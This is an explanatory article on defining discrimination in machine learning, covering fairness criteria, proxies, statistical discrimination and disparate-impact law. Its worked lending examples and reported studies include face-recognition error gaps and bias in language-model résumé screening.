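# Defining Discrimination in Machine Learning: Competing Fairness Criteria and Learning from Biased Data

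## The setting: labels, scores, groups and errors

Algorithmic fairness is the study of when decisions that rely on a statistical model treat people unjustly, especially when they discriminate against a group, such as a race or a sex. Banks use such models to decide on loans, employers to screen applicants, and courts to set bail. The debate about machine learning is fairly recent, but it resembles older work by psychometricians, who have studied since the 1960s whether educational tests predict performance fairly (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, 2020). Researchers have since proposed dozens of mathematical criteria for non-discrimination, and they still disagree about which, if any, captures what is wrong with discriminating.

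### Learning from past cases

Most of the models in question come from supervised learning, in which a program learns from past cases to predict the outcomes of new ones. A lender, for example, starts with records of earlier borrowers. Each record holds some features (X), such as income and credit history, and a label (Y), the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, which is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not. The learning algorithm then looks for a function of the features that fits the labels as closely as possible. Least squares, one of the oldest methods, picks the function r that minimises the sum of (r(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² over all past cases i.

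The function that minimizes squared error is r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), the share of positive labels among people whose features are x. *Classification*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, compares it to a lookup table in which a lender finds the row with an applicant's features and reads off how often people in that row repaid. No lender has enough past borrowers to fill every row, so a learning algorithm has to approximate the function.

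The model outputs a score (R). A score of 0.7 is best read as a rate among the people who receive it. If the score is accurate, about seven in ten of them will repay, though each person either will or won't.

The label is only what somebody wrote down. The target is what the decision-maker really wants to know, and the two can come apart: a court cares about crime, while its data hold arrests. (Many authors use "target" for Y itself, which makes the gap harder to see.)

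### From score to decision

A lender usually turns a score R, which is a prediction, into a decision Ŷ by setting a threshold t and approving the applicant if R is at least t. Where to put the threshold depends on how much each kind of mistake costs, which can't be determined from data about borrowers' habits alone. Suppose the lender earns g on a repaid loan and loses l on a default. Approving someone with score s then earns s·g − (1 − s)·l on average, which is above zero when s > l/(g + l). The threshold is 0.5 if a default costs as much as a repaid loan earns, and 0.8 if it costs four times as much. The model and scores are the same in both cases, but fewer people may get loans in the second.

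It helps to ask whether a complaint about a model concerns its prediction or how someone used it. The scores could be accurate but the threshold needlessly strict, or the range of options could be the problem. Mitchell and colleagues note that a lender could offer longer terms or lower interest instead of a plain yes or no, and that a lender's decisions can satisfy fairness criteria even if none of the options was acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes tools that distribute benefits and burdens, which take up most of the literature, from tools that don't, such as face recognition that unlocks a phone.

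The set-up assumes that the decision does not change the outcome the model predicts. *Classification* describes this as a major assumption that often fails. For example, a school may help a student it predicts will drop out, and the help may lead the student to stay. Similarly, a borrower's ability to repay depends partly on the terms of the loan.

### Groups and base rates

A protected attribute (A) is a characteristic on which decisions should not discriminate. Under US law, these include race, sex, religion and disability. Technical papers more often use the term "sensitive attribute". The attribute divides the population into groups. A group's base rate is the share of its members whose label is positive. Base rates often differ between groups, sometimes because of earlier injustice, and these differences cause much of the difficulty with fairness criteria.

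The choice of groups also affects which discrimination an analyst detects. Mitchell and colleagues cite the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's work on employment suits that Black women lost. The women could not prove sex discrimination, because white women had not suffered the same treatment, or race discrimination, because Black men had not. An analyst who splits applicants by sex, and then separately by race, can miss discrimination specific to Black women.

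### A lender and two groups of applicants

In a hypothetical example, a lender has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. (A alone stands for the protected attribute, while "group A" is one of the two groups it defines.) In group A, 60 applicants would repay a loan, and in group B, 30 would, so the base rates are 60% and 30%. The lender uses a model with the same error rates in both groups, approving 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of the people who would not.

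| | Group A: would repay | Group A: would not repay | Group B: would repay | Group B: would not repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 48 | 8 | 24 | 14 |
| Denied | 12 | 32 | 6 | 56 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 30 | 70 |

Statisticians call such a table of decisions against outcomes a confusion matrix. With repayment as the positive outcome, the 48 and the 24 are true positives, people the lender approved who would repay. The 8 and the 14 are false positives, people it approved who would default. The 12 and the 6 are false negatives, people it turned down who would repay, and the 32 and the 56 are true negatives.

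The example assumes that the labels are correct and known for all 200 people. A real lender never finds out whether the people it turned down would have repaid. The example also doesn't specify any scores, and many different sets of scores could produce the same approvals.

Three rates come up constantly, and they differ mainly in what goes in the denominator:

- The true positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1), is the share of actual positives that the model marks positive. In group A that is 48 out of 60.
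- The false positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0), is the share of actual negatives that the model marks positive, or 8 out of 40.
- The positive predictive value, P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1), turns the condition round. It is the share of people marked positive who really are positive, or 48 out of 56.

The false positive rate is easy to confuse with the false discovery rate, which divides false positives by everyone the model marked positive. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry makes this mistake. For this lender, the false positive rate is 20% in both groups (8 of 40 and 14 of 70), but the false discovery rate is 14% in group A (8 of 56) and 37% in group B (14 of 38).

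In credit, "positive" can refer to either repayment or default. *Classification* warns that people who model loan default commonly make default the positive class, so a "false positive" is a good borrower the lender refused. Under that convention, this lender's positive predictive value would be 73% for group A and 90% for group B, making B the group with the higher value instead of A. It is worth checking which outcome each paper on credit calls positive before comparing their results.

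### One table, several verdicts

Here are the main rates for both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (share approved) | 56% | 38% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value | 86% | 63% |
| Share of denied applicants who would have repaid | 27% | 10% |
| Accuracy (share of all decisions that were correct) | 80% | 80% |

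Someone speaking for group B can object that the selection rates differ, because the lender approved 38 applicants from group B and 56 from the other group, out of the same number of applicants. The lender can reply that, in both groups, creditworthy applicants had an 80% chance of approval, uncreditworthy applicants had a 20% chance, and overall accuracy was the same.

But group A has a complaint too. Of the applicants the lender rejected, 27% in group A would have repaid, compared with 10% in group B. Of those it approved, 14% in group A would default, compared with 37% in group B. By these figures, the lender seems to have held group A to a stricter standard.

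All of these people did their arithmetic correctly. The lender applied the same two rates, 80% and 20%, to groups with different proportions of repayers, which is enough to make the other numbers differ. The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, had much the same structure. Several theorems show that such conflicts are usually unavoidable when base rates differ.

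Equal accuracy is perhaps the least informative line in the table. A lender that refused every applicant in group B would still be correct for 70 of them, because 70 would not repay. Accuracy doesn't distinguish between refusing someone who would have repaid and lending to someone who can't, though these mistakes affect people very differently.

*Classification* sorts the many proposed criteria into three families, according to what they equalise across groups:

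- Equal selection rates, or "independence": the score or decision is statistically unrelated to group membership.
- Equal error rates, or "separation": among people with the same actual outcome, the score or decision is unrelated to group membership.
- Equal meaning of scores, or "sufficiency": among people with the same score or decision, the actual outcome is unrelated to group membership.

The lender meets the second of these conditions and fails the other two.

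### A criterion is not yet a definition of discrimination

Each of these criteria is a property of the joint distribution of the protected attribute, the label, and the score or decision, so anyone who knows that distribution can compute whether the criterion holds. Whether a lender who fails it has wronged anybody is a separate question that needs a moral argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writers in this field often skip that argument and treat some disparity as plainly unfair without explaining what they take fairness to require. Mitchell and colleagues argue that any mathematical definition of fairness encodes social goals, and that the formula has no meaning apart from the setting in which someone uses it.

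US law has two main concepts of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that burdens one group more without adequate justification. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) illustrates disparate impact with a stockroom that hires only people at least six feet tall. The rule doesn't mention sex, but it excludes far more women than men. The employer might argue that workers have to reach the top shelves, and the applicants might reply that they could use step stools.

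Neither idea corresponds to a single line in the lender's table. Two lenders could have identical tables even if one uses the race on each applicant's form to set the threshold for approval and the other never learns anyone's race. Every criterion that refers only to group, outcome and decision gives the same result for both lenders, but only the first is open to the obvious charge of disparate treatment.

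Disparate impact seems closer to a statistical criterion because a case begins with a gap in outcomes, but according to the Congressional Research Service, there is no liability "based solely on a showing of a statistical disparity". The plaintiff must show that a particular policy caused the gap, and the defendant may then try to justify the policy. *Group Fairness Metrics*, a tutorial by the computer scientist Hilde Weerts, describes equal selection rates as only "very loosely inspired" by disparate impact and its European counterpart, indirect discrimination. It warns that a model can satisfy the metric without complying with the law.

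The law can also change while the numbers stay the same. Courts and agencies had applied disparate impact to lending under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal statute against credit discrimination. On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation under that act, issued a final rule that removes the "effects test" and denies that the act provides for disparate-impact liability, according to the CFPB's page on the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*. The rule's effective date is July 21, 2026, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026).

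On October 29, the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued over the rule. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' argument that the bureau has reversed a longstanding ban on lending practices that have discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification. Whether the gap between 56% and 38% could support a claim against a lender therefore depends partly on how courts treat the rule, which can't be determined from the table.

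The table's rates cover only people who applied, but the same lawsuit also concerns people who may be discouraged from applying. The bureau also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, a protection that, as Rouzer describes it, had stopped lenders from choosing to keep their branches and marketing out of Black communities. A lender that kept its branches and marketing away from group B might receive 20 applications from the group instead of 100, and it could still approve 80% of the repayers and 20% of the non-repayers among those applicants.

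## Why an accurate model can still discriminate

Wrong labels can cause discrimination, but a model can also discriminate when every label is correct and most of its predictions are right. The lender in the example made mistakes at the same rates in both groups, but many real models don't. Even equal error rates don't rule out every kind of discrimination.

### Accuracy is an average

Suppose a model makes correct predictions for 95% of the people in a group of 900 and 60% of those in a group of 100. It gets 855 + 60 = 915 of the 1,000 cases right, so its overall accuracy is 91.5%. Someone who saw only that figure could not tell that the model does little better than a coin flip for the smaller group.

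Training tends to produce this pattern because a learning algorithm minimises the total error over all cases. A gain of one percentage point in the larger group fixes nine predictions, the same number as a nine-point gain in the smaller group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a representative sample can still contain too few members of a minority for reliable predictions about them. Equal numbers from each group may not be enough either. The entry describes face-analysis software that worked less well for women because its training photos showed celebrities, and famous women tend to wear more makeup than other women.

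Face recognition is well suited to measuring unequal accuracy because the testers know who is in each photo. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), from Britain's measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory, evaluates the Cognitec software that British police use to match photos of unknown people against custody photos. The laboratory searched for 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the Police Cadets among about 180,000 images, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women.

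When the database contained another photo of the volunteer, the software ranked it first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, or 99.91%. But if the volunteer isn't in the database, any match is false and could draw an innocent person into an investigation. How often false matches occur depends on the threshold, the similarity score a photo needs to count as a match.

| | False matches, threshold 0.8 | True matches found, threshold 0.9 |
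|---|---|---|
| All | 2.7% | 91.9% |
| White | 0.04% | 91.3% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 97.9% |
| Black | 5.5% | 86.9% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 83.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 90.1% |

As in the employment suits that Crenshaw studied, separate figures for race and for sex (3.8% for women) would hide the 9.9% for Black women. That figure is rough because it comes from just 60 Black women, but the gap between them and Black men is too large to be due to chance. At the stricter threshold of 0.9, false matches disappeared for everyone, but the software missed more true matches, at rates that differed between groups.

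The laboratory points out that whom police search for can affect who gets falsely matched more than the software does. But its own figures suggest that the software also matters a lot. If searches reflected the demographics of arrests, Black women would make up 1% of the people searched for but 9% of the top-ranked false matches at a threshold of 0.7.

A replacement made by Idemia did much better on the same photos. According to the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), it made no mistakes over a wide range of thresholds, so there were no gaps between groups. The gaps came back outside that range. At a threshold strict enough to miss 5% of true matches overall, the software found 95.3% of true matches for Black men and 90.2% for Black women. The test photos were also mostly clear, unlike many police images.

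The Home Office had bought a replacement for the biased facial recognition system by December 2025, according to its *Summary* (2025), which puts police use of the system at around 25,000 searches a month. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that forces had earlier lobbied successfully to use it after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. In November 2026 police inspectors still found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays a Guardian story. Gaps between groups also persist in tests by the US standards agency, as Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*.

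### Deleting the protected attribute

Deleting the protected attribute from the data achieves "fairness through unawareness". Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call this approach ineffective because of "redundant encodings", which are ways to predict the protected attribute from other features. In a segregated city, for example, a ZIP code is a good guide to an applicant's race.

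A model can infer an applicant's group even when no single feature predicts it well. Suppose a lender's form has many yes-or-no questions, and on each one 60% of group B and 40% of group A answer yes. If the groups are the same size and the answers are independent within each group, the odds that an applicant belongs to group B start at 1 to 1, and each yes multiplies them by 1.5 while each no divides them by 1.5. Guessing each applicant's group from the majority of their answers is right 60% of the time with one question, 68% with five, 85% with 25 and 98% with 101. Real answers partly repeat the same information, so a lender would need more of them to reach the same accuracy, but lenders have a lot of data.

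A learning algorithm trained only to predict repayment can do this, because group membership helps predict repayment. In group A, 60% would repay, compared with only 30% in group B. If the 101 answers held no other information about repayment, the model's scores would be close to 0.6 for most of group A and close to 0.3 for most of group B. With a threshold of 0.5, the lender would approve nearly everyone in group A and refuse nearly everyone in group B, without asking applicants which group they belonged to.

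Deleting group membership from a model's inputs can shrink or widen the gap between its average predictions for two groups, depending on which other inputs it has. *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a chapter from Stanford's MSE 125 course, compares two models in a simulation. The first uses group membership, repayment ability and a proxy resembling a ZIP code. Its average predictions for the two groups differ by 0.105, which is also the true difference in repayment. The second uses only the proxy, and its average predictions differ by 0.147. This wider gap can't be attributed to deleting group membership alone, because the second model also lacks the measure of ability. Removing only group membership reduces the gap to roughly 0.04 under the same assumptions.

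Perhaps the lender should delete the proxies too. In the broad sense, a proxy is any permitted feature that carries information about a protected attribute. That includes income, and a lender that deleted everything of the kind would have little left to go on. Scholars have therefore tried to say which proxies are objectionable, and the Stanford Encyclopedia describes several attempts:

- A feature might count only if it correlates strongly with the attribute.
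- It might count only if the correlation is the sole reason it predicts the outcome. Attendance at a women's college could then be a proxy for sex in a model that picks software engineers, but a ZIP code would not be a proxy for race in lending, because it also reflects wealth.
- It might count if past injustice produced the correlation, which would bring ZIP codes back in.
- It might count only if someone chose it in order to select for or against the group.

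Some philosophers doubt that race and sex can be separated from their correlates at all.

Deleting the attribute also prevents comparisons between groups, because nobody knows who is in them. d'Alessandro, O'Neil and LaGatta (2019), in *Conscientious Classification*, call this a paradox. A firm that doesn't know its applicants' race runs less risk of unintentional disparate treatment but is also less able to detect discrimination.

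Employers who anonymise résumés rely on unawareness. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested how well it works with 18 language models. They started with 100 neutral résumés for jobs in Singapore and made 40 variants of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. The qualifications stayed the same, and none of the variants included a name.

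The details added to the résumés revealed which groups applicants belonged to. Tan and colleagues asked the model Gemini 3 Flash to guess each applicant's sex and scored it on F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. It scored 0.474 when the résumé listed only languages, which is about what random guessing would achieve. The score rose to 0.774 with activities, 0.861 with volunteering as well, and 0.980 with hobbies too. For ethnicity, the score was about 0.97 with languages alone.

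The models also preferred some groups. When choosing between a variant and the neutral original, they gave the best- and worst-treated groups win rates that differed by 6.5 percentage points on average. When they scored résumés one at a time, the two groups' chances of getting the top score for a job differed by an average of 6.3 points. Asking the models to explain briefly before answering raised both averages to 7.2 points, though the gap shrank for some models. Some gap between the best and worst of eight groups would appear by chance, but the groups ranked similarly across models. Chinese men most often came first, and Indian and Malay candidates tended to come last.

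A hobby such as a robotics club could be evidence of skill as well as of sex. As a check, Tan and colleagues varied only the languages, which none of the jobs required, and the Chinese version won most often in all four models they tested. They deliberately chose stereotypical markers, so their figures measure how vulnerable the models are, not how much discrimination happens in real hiring. The experiment also doesn't prove that the models inferred an applicant's group and acted on it. A preference for particular hobbies would produce the same gaps and do the same harm to applicants.

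### Features that are less informative for one group

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 loan applicants. Everyone in group A has borrowed from a bank before, and nobody in group B has. In group A, 54 of the 60 applicants with clean records would repay, as would 6 of the 40 with blemished records. An accurate model gives these applicants scores of 0.9 and 0.15. Everyone in group B has an empty file, so they all get 0.3, the repayment rate among people with empty files. With a threshold of 0.5, the lender approves 60 people in group A and nobody in group B. It rejects the 30 people in group B who would repay because their files look the same as those of the 70 who wouldn't.

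More data of the same kind would not help, because a million empty files are no more informative than a hundred. The lender would need different data, such as records of rent payments. Hardt and colleagues want a fairness criterion that shifts the burden of poor prediction from the disadvantaged group to the decision-maker, partly to give the decision-maker a reason to look for better features.

Uninformative features don't always hurt the people they describe. If 60% of group B would repay, the lender would approve everyone in the group, including the 40% who would default. Such features put people at a disadvantage when the threshold is above the group's average, as it often will be for scarce jobs or cheap loans.

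Using an informative feature can still put some people at a disadvantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes this problem, which the philosopher David Gray Grant calls "evidentiary unfairness". Disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes, so those who would repay a loan find it hard to show that they would. For example, a reliable borrower in a poor neighbourhood still has an address that predicts default.

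### Statistical discrimination

Using group membership sometimes makes predictions more accurate. Suppose the lender knows nothing about its 200 applicants except their groups. If it ignores the groups, it gives every applicant a 45% chance of repaying, so with a threshold of 0.5 it refuses everyone and is right about 110 people. If it uses the groups, it approves all of group A and refuses all of group B, and is right about 130 people: the 60 in group A who would repay and the 70 in group B who wouldn't. Accuracy rises from 55% to 65%, but the lender turns away 30 creditworthy people because of their group.

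Economists call this statistical discrimination. Edmund Phelps gave a simple model of it in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (1972). An employer wants to know an applicant's ability q, but has only a test score y = q + u, where u is random error. If ability and error are independent and normally distributed, the best estimate of ability is

γy + (1 − γ)μ

where μ is the average ability in the applicant's group and γ is the reliability of the test, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from ability. If the test is perfect, γ is 1 and the group drops out. If γ is 0.5, and the groups average 60 and 50, two applicants who both score 70 get estimates of 65 and 60.

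This can happen even when the groups don't differ in ability. If both average 60, but γ is only 0.25 for one of them, an applicant from that group who scores 70 gets an estimate of 62.5 instead of 65. This is a milder version of the case with empty files. The lower γ also helps weak applicants, since someone in that group who scores 50 gets 57.5 instead of 55.

Kenneth Arrow, in *The Theory of Discrimination* (1973), showed how employers' beliefs can become self-fulfilling. Suppose employers can't observe who has trained for skilled work, and believe that few people in group B have. They offer group B few skilled jobs, so people in group B gain little from training. Few of them train, and the belief becomes accurate even if the groups started out identical.

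None of this requires prejudice. In *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), Gary Becker modelled prejudice as a taste that leads an employer to give up profit to avoid a group. Such an employer would keep discriminating even with a perfect test, whereas Phelps's employer would stop. Real cases are often less clear, because people who dislike a group may also believe false things about it.

The law often forbids statistical discrimination even when the generalisation is true. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer required women to pay about 15% more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The US Supreme Court accepted that generalisation but still held that the higher contributions were sex discrimination, because the statute protects individuals and many women don't live as long as the average man.

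This can't be the whole justification, because almost any prediction treats people according to averages. If a lender refuses an applicant over an old default, that applicant may be an exception too. A ban that singles out race and sex needs a further reason why those generalisations are worse. One reason, suggested by Arrow's model, is that acting on the generalisation may keep it true. Another is that equality sometimes requires ignoring real differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of airport screening, where everyone's bags are scanned even though some passengers pose more risk than others.

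But ignoring a predictive attribute can also harm the group the law is meant to protect. Women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a risk score that ignores sex tends to overstate women's risk. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted accuracy as a reason to include sex in a risk tool.

The same can happen in lending. In the Stanford simulation, the model that uses only the proxy predicts that 47.8% of the lower-repaying group will repay, but 49.9% do, and it overestimates repayment in the higher-repaying group. Adding group membership back as an input would correct both averages. A US lender can't do this because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars protected attributes as inputs to credit-scoring models, according to Stanford MSE 125.

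## Equal selection rates: demographic parity and the law of disparate impact

The lender in the example approves 56 of 100 applicants from group A and 38 of 100 from group B. Demographic parity requires those two rates to be equal. In symbols,

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

where a and b are the two groups. Knowing someone's group then gives no information about whether they got a loan. The same condition can apply to scores, where it is stricter, because scores that are independent of the group produce equal selection rates at every threshold.

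### Measuring the gap

Hardly any model satisfies the condition exactly, so analysts measure how far it falls short. They can subtract one rate from the other, which gives 18 percentage points for this lender, or divide, which gives 38/56 = 0.68. The same gap can produce very different ratios. An employer that hires 2% of one group and 6% of another has a gap of four points and a ratio of 0.33. A lender that approves 94% of one group and 98% of another has the same gap but a ratio of 0.96. The ratio also depends on whether one compares approvals or rejections, since the second lender rejects one group three times as often as the other.

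US employment law has a well-known benchmark for the ratio, the "four-fifths rule". The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the federal law against job discrimination, and three other agencies adopted it in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the rule, federal enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). The lender's ratio of 0.68 is below that threshold. With 56 approvals in group A, the lender would need 45 in group B to reach four-fifths.

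The rule is a guideline for enforcers, written for hiring rather than lending, and it does not define illegal discrimination. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) adds that smaller differences can count as adverse impact if they are significant, while larger ones may not count if they involve only a few people. For example, an employer that hires two of five men and one of five women has a ratio of 0.5, but hiring one more woman would close the gap. Chance is a poor explanation for the lender's gap, because a difference of 18 points or more would occur only about 1% of the time if the lender approved both groups at the same underlying rate.

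Computer scientists have sometimes treated the 80% benchmark as the law, although in court a low ratio is at most the beginning of a case. According to Hardt and colleagues, the formal definition of "limiting disparate impact" by Feldman and colleagues consists of the 80% ratio.

### Comparing applicants who are alike

The lender might reply that its two groups differ in ways that matter for lending. Conditional demographic parity allows for this. It requires equal selection rates among people who are alike in some legitimate feature L:

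P(Ŷ = 1 | L = l, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | L = l, A = b) for every value l.

Suppose the applicants' incomes look like this.

| | Group A: applied | Group A: approved | Group B: applied | Group B: approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 80 | 52 | 40 | 26 |
| Lower income | 20 | 4 | 60 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 56 | 100 | 38 |

The lender approves 65% of higher-income applicants and 20% of lower-income applicants in both groups. It satisfies the conditional criterion exactly, and the 18-point gap between the groups comes entirely from the difference in incomes. The best-known real case of this kind is graduate admission to Berkeley in 1973, which Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell analysed in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975). The university admitted about 44% of men and 35% of women, but most of the gap disappeared within departments, because women applied more often to departments that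 rejected most applicants.

The result then depends heavily on which features count as legitimate. US banks used to refuse loans in neighbourhoods where many Black people lived, a practice known as redlining. A bank that did this could treat Black and white residents of each neighbourhood identically and so pass a test that conditioned on neighbourhood. Žliobaitė (2015), in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, uses this example to argue that treating "twins" alike is not enough. Differences between groups must also be no larger than the permitted features justify, and she calls working out how large that is "non-trivial and very challenging".

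An analyst can also condition on too much. If L includes every feature the model uses, any model that ignores the protected attribute passes automatically, and the criterion amounts to fairness through unawareness.

### Reasons to want equal rates

An auditor can check demographic parity without outcome labels, using only a lender's decisions and each applicant's group. The check can be done on the day the lender makes the decisions. To compare error rates, the auditor also needs to know who repaid, which can take years to learn, and whether the applicants the lender refused would have repaid. Any mistakes in that information carry over into the error rates.

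This makes the criterion attractive when there is reason to distrust the label, for example because past discrimination shaped it. A lender's error rates could be equal across groups when measured against a record that understates how reliably group B repays loans. Comparing selection rates at least does not depend on that record.

The criterion also suits goods that people should share regardless of what a model predicts about them. If a city advertises free job training, it may want men and women to see the advertisement equally often, even if men click on it more. Predicted clicks would justify showing it to men more often only if the city's goal were to get clicks.

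Another argument for equal hiring rates is that they could break a cycle of self-fulfilling beliefs. In Arrow's model, members of group B don't train for skilled work because employers won't give them skilled jobs. Equal rates could make training worthwhile. But Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury, in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1993), showed that the policy can also backfire. An employer who still thinks few people in group B have trained may meet the requirement by lowering its standard for them. Untrained people then get skilled jobs anyway, so they have less reason to train, and the employer's belief stays accurate. Which outcome occurs depends on the labour market, and the criterion is met in both cases.

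### Forty-five approvals in each group

Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity permits some decisions that look plainly unfair and forbids some that look fair. They credit both objections to *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), by Dwork and colleagues.

Suppose the lender must approve 45 people from each group, and that 60 people in group A and 30 in group B would repay. The table shows whom four lenders would approve.

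| | Group A: would repay | Group A: would default | Group B: would repay | Group B: would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor, no parity | 60 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Perfect predictor, forced to approve 45 each | 45 | 0 | 30 | 15 |
| Careful with A, random with B (average) | 45 | 0 | 13.5 | 31.5 |
| Careful with A, hostile to B | 45 | 0 | 0 | 45 |

The last three lenders all satisfy demographic parity. In group B, the hostile lender gives loans only to people who can't repay them, which hurts the borrowers and leaves 30 creditworthy applicants without loans. Dwork and colleagues point out that someone could do this on purpose, to create a bad record that would justify discrimination later. The random lender may have no bad motive. As Hardt and colleagues observe, its pattern can arise because there is little or no training data for one group.

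The first lender makes no mistakes, yet it fails with a ratio of 0.5. To comply, it would have to refuse 15 people who would repay and lend to 15 who would not. Hardt and colleagues reject any criterion that rules out a perfect predictor, because they think such a predictor "can hardly be considered discriminatory".

In practice no lender predicts perfectly, and how much parity costs a lender depends on its model. Suppose the lender in the running example keeps its model and reaches 45 approvals in each group by randomly picking 11 approved applicants in group A to refuse and 7 refused applicants in group B to approve. On average it would then make about 63 loans that are repaid and 27 that are not, compared with 72 and 22 before. A lender with detailed scores could do better by changing its decisions only in borderline cases, though Hardt and colleagues still found demographic parity costly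 in their study of credit scores.

Defenders of parity can answer the first objection by treating parity as one requirement among several. Other requirements can rule out choosing applicants who will default, and a lender that wants its money back already has reason to avoid them. The second objection is harder to answer this way, because a perfect predictor fails parity whatever other requirements are added. Defenders have to argue that accurate predictions can still be unfair, perhaps because an earlier injustice explains why fewer people in group B can repay.

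### How a disparate-impact case works

The law of disparate impact never required equal selection rates. It began with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which a power company required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black workers disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to doing the job. The US Supreme Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Congress wrote the theory into Title VII, the federal employment discrimination statute, in 1991. A case now has three steps, which the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out from the statute:

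1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

A ratio alone does not satisfy the first step. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that the cannery jobs went mostly to nonwhite workers and the better jobs mostly to white ones. The Supreme Court held that they also had to identify the specific practice responsible for the disparity. At the second step, the employer has the burden of proof and will probably lose if it offers no justification, as an EEOC letter explains.

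Courts have recognised similar claims under fair housing and equal credit laws, according to Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*. A claim against the lender might go as follows. Applicants from group B show that the model's use of a feature such as the applicant's college produces much of the gap between their group's 38 approvals and group A's 56. The lender shows that the feature helps predict repayment. The applicants then present another model that approves 45 repayers and 7 defaulters in group A, and 27 repayers and 15 defaulters in group B. This model makes the same number of good loans (72) and bad loans (22) as the lender's, but raises the ratio of selection rates from 0.68 to 0.81.

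Such alternatives may be common in machine learning, because many different models can predict about equally well overall while making different mistakes. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) therefore argues that companies should have a duty to search for less discriminatory models. A lender can do this more easily than a rejected applicant, who has neither the data nor the model.

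### Indirect discrimination in Europe

The European counterpart is indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. Žliobaitė gives the example of a club that accepts only driving licences as proof of identity, which excludes people who can't see well enough to drive. The EU's equality directives allow such a rule if it has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. A club that wants to check ages could accept passports, so its rule would probably fail that test. But the EU directive that covers disability applies only to employment and occupation, so national law would govern a customer's complaint against the club.

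The necessity test serves much the same purpose as the inquiry into less discriminatory alternatives in US law. The directives contain no four-fifths rule. They also cover rules that *would* put a group at a disadvantage, so a claimant may not always need statistics.

### Different thresholds for different groups

A lender that wants equal selection rates could lower the threshold for group B and raise it for group A. Two applicants who both score 0.5 might then get different decisions because of their group. That looks like disparate treatment, or direct discrimination in Europe, whatever the lender's motive.

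The 1991 act that wrote disparate impact into Title VII also explicitly forbids US employers to adjust test scores, or use different cutoffs, on the basis of race or sex. In lending, the bar on using protected attributes as inputs to credit scoring models is an obstacle to similar adjustments. In Europe, Finland's equality tribunal ruled in 2018 against a credit company that scored applicants partly by their sex and first language. The man who complained would have got credit if he had been a woman.

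The law is less clear on whether a company may take race into account when designing a rule that it then applies to everyone. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping the results would make it liable for disparate impact. But the Court said that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to be fair to people of every race.

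Žliobaitė draws a similar line for machine learning. A model should not take the protected attribute as an input when it makes decisions, but a learning algorithm may use it during training to reduce discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the US executive branch on the law, takes a stricter view. It holds that even race-neutral actions are intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, a lender that switched to the model in the last example to narrow the gap could be committing intentional discrimination. But refusing to adopt such an alternative can make a company liable at the third step.

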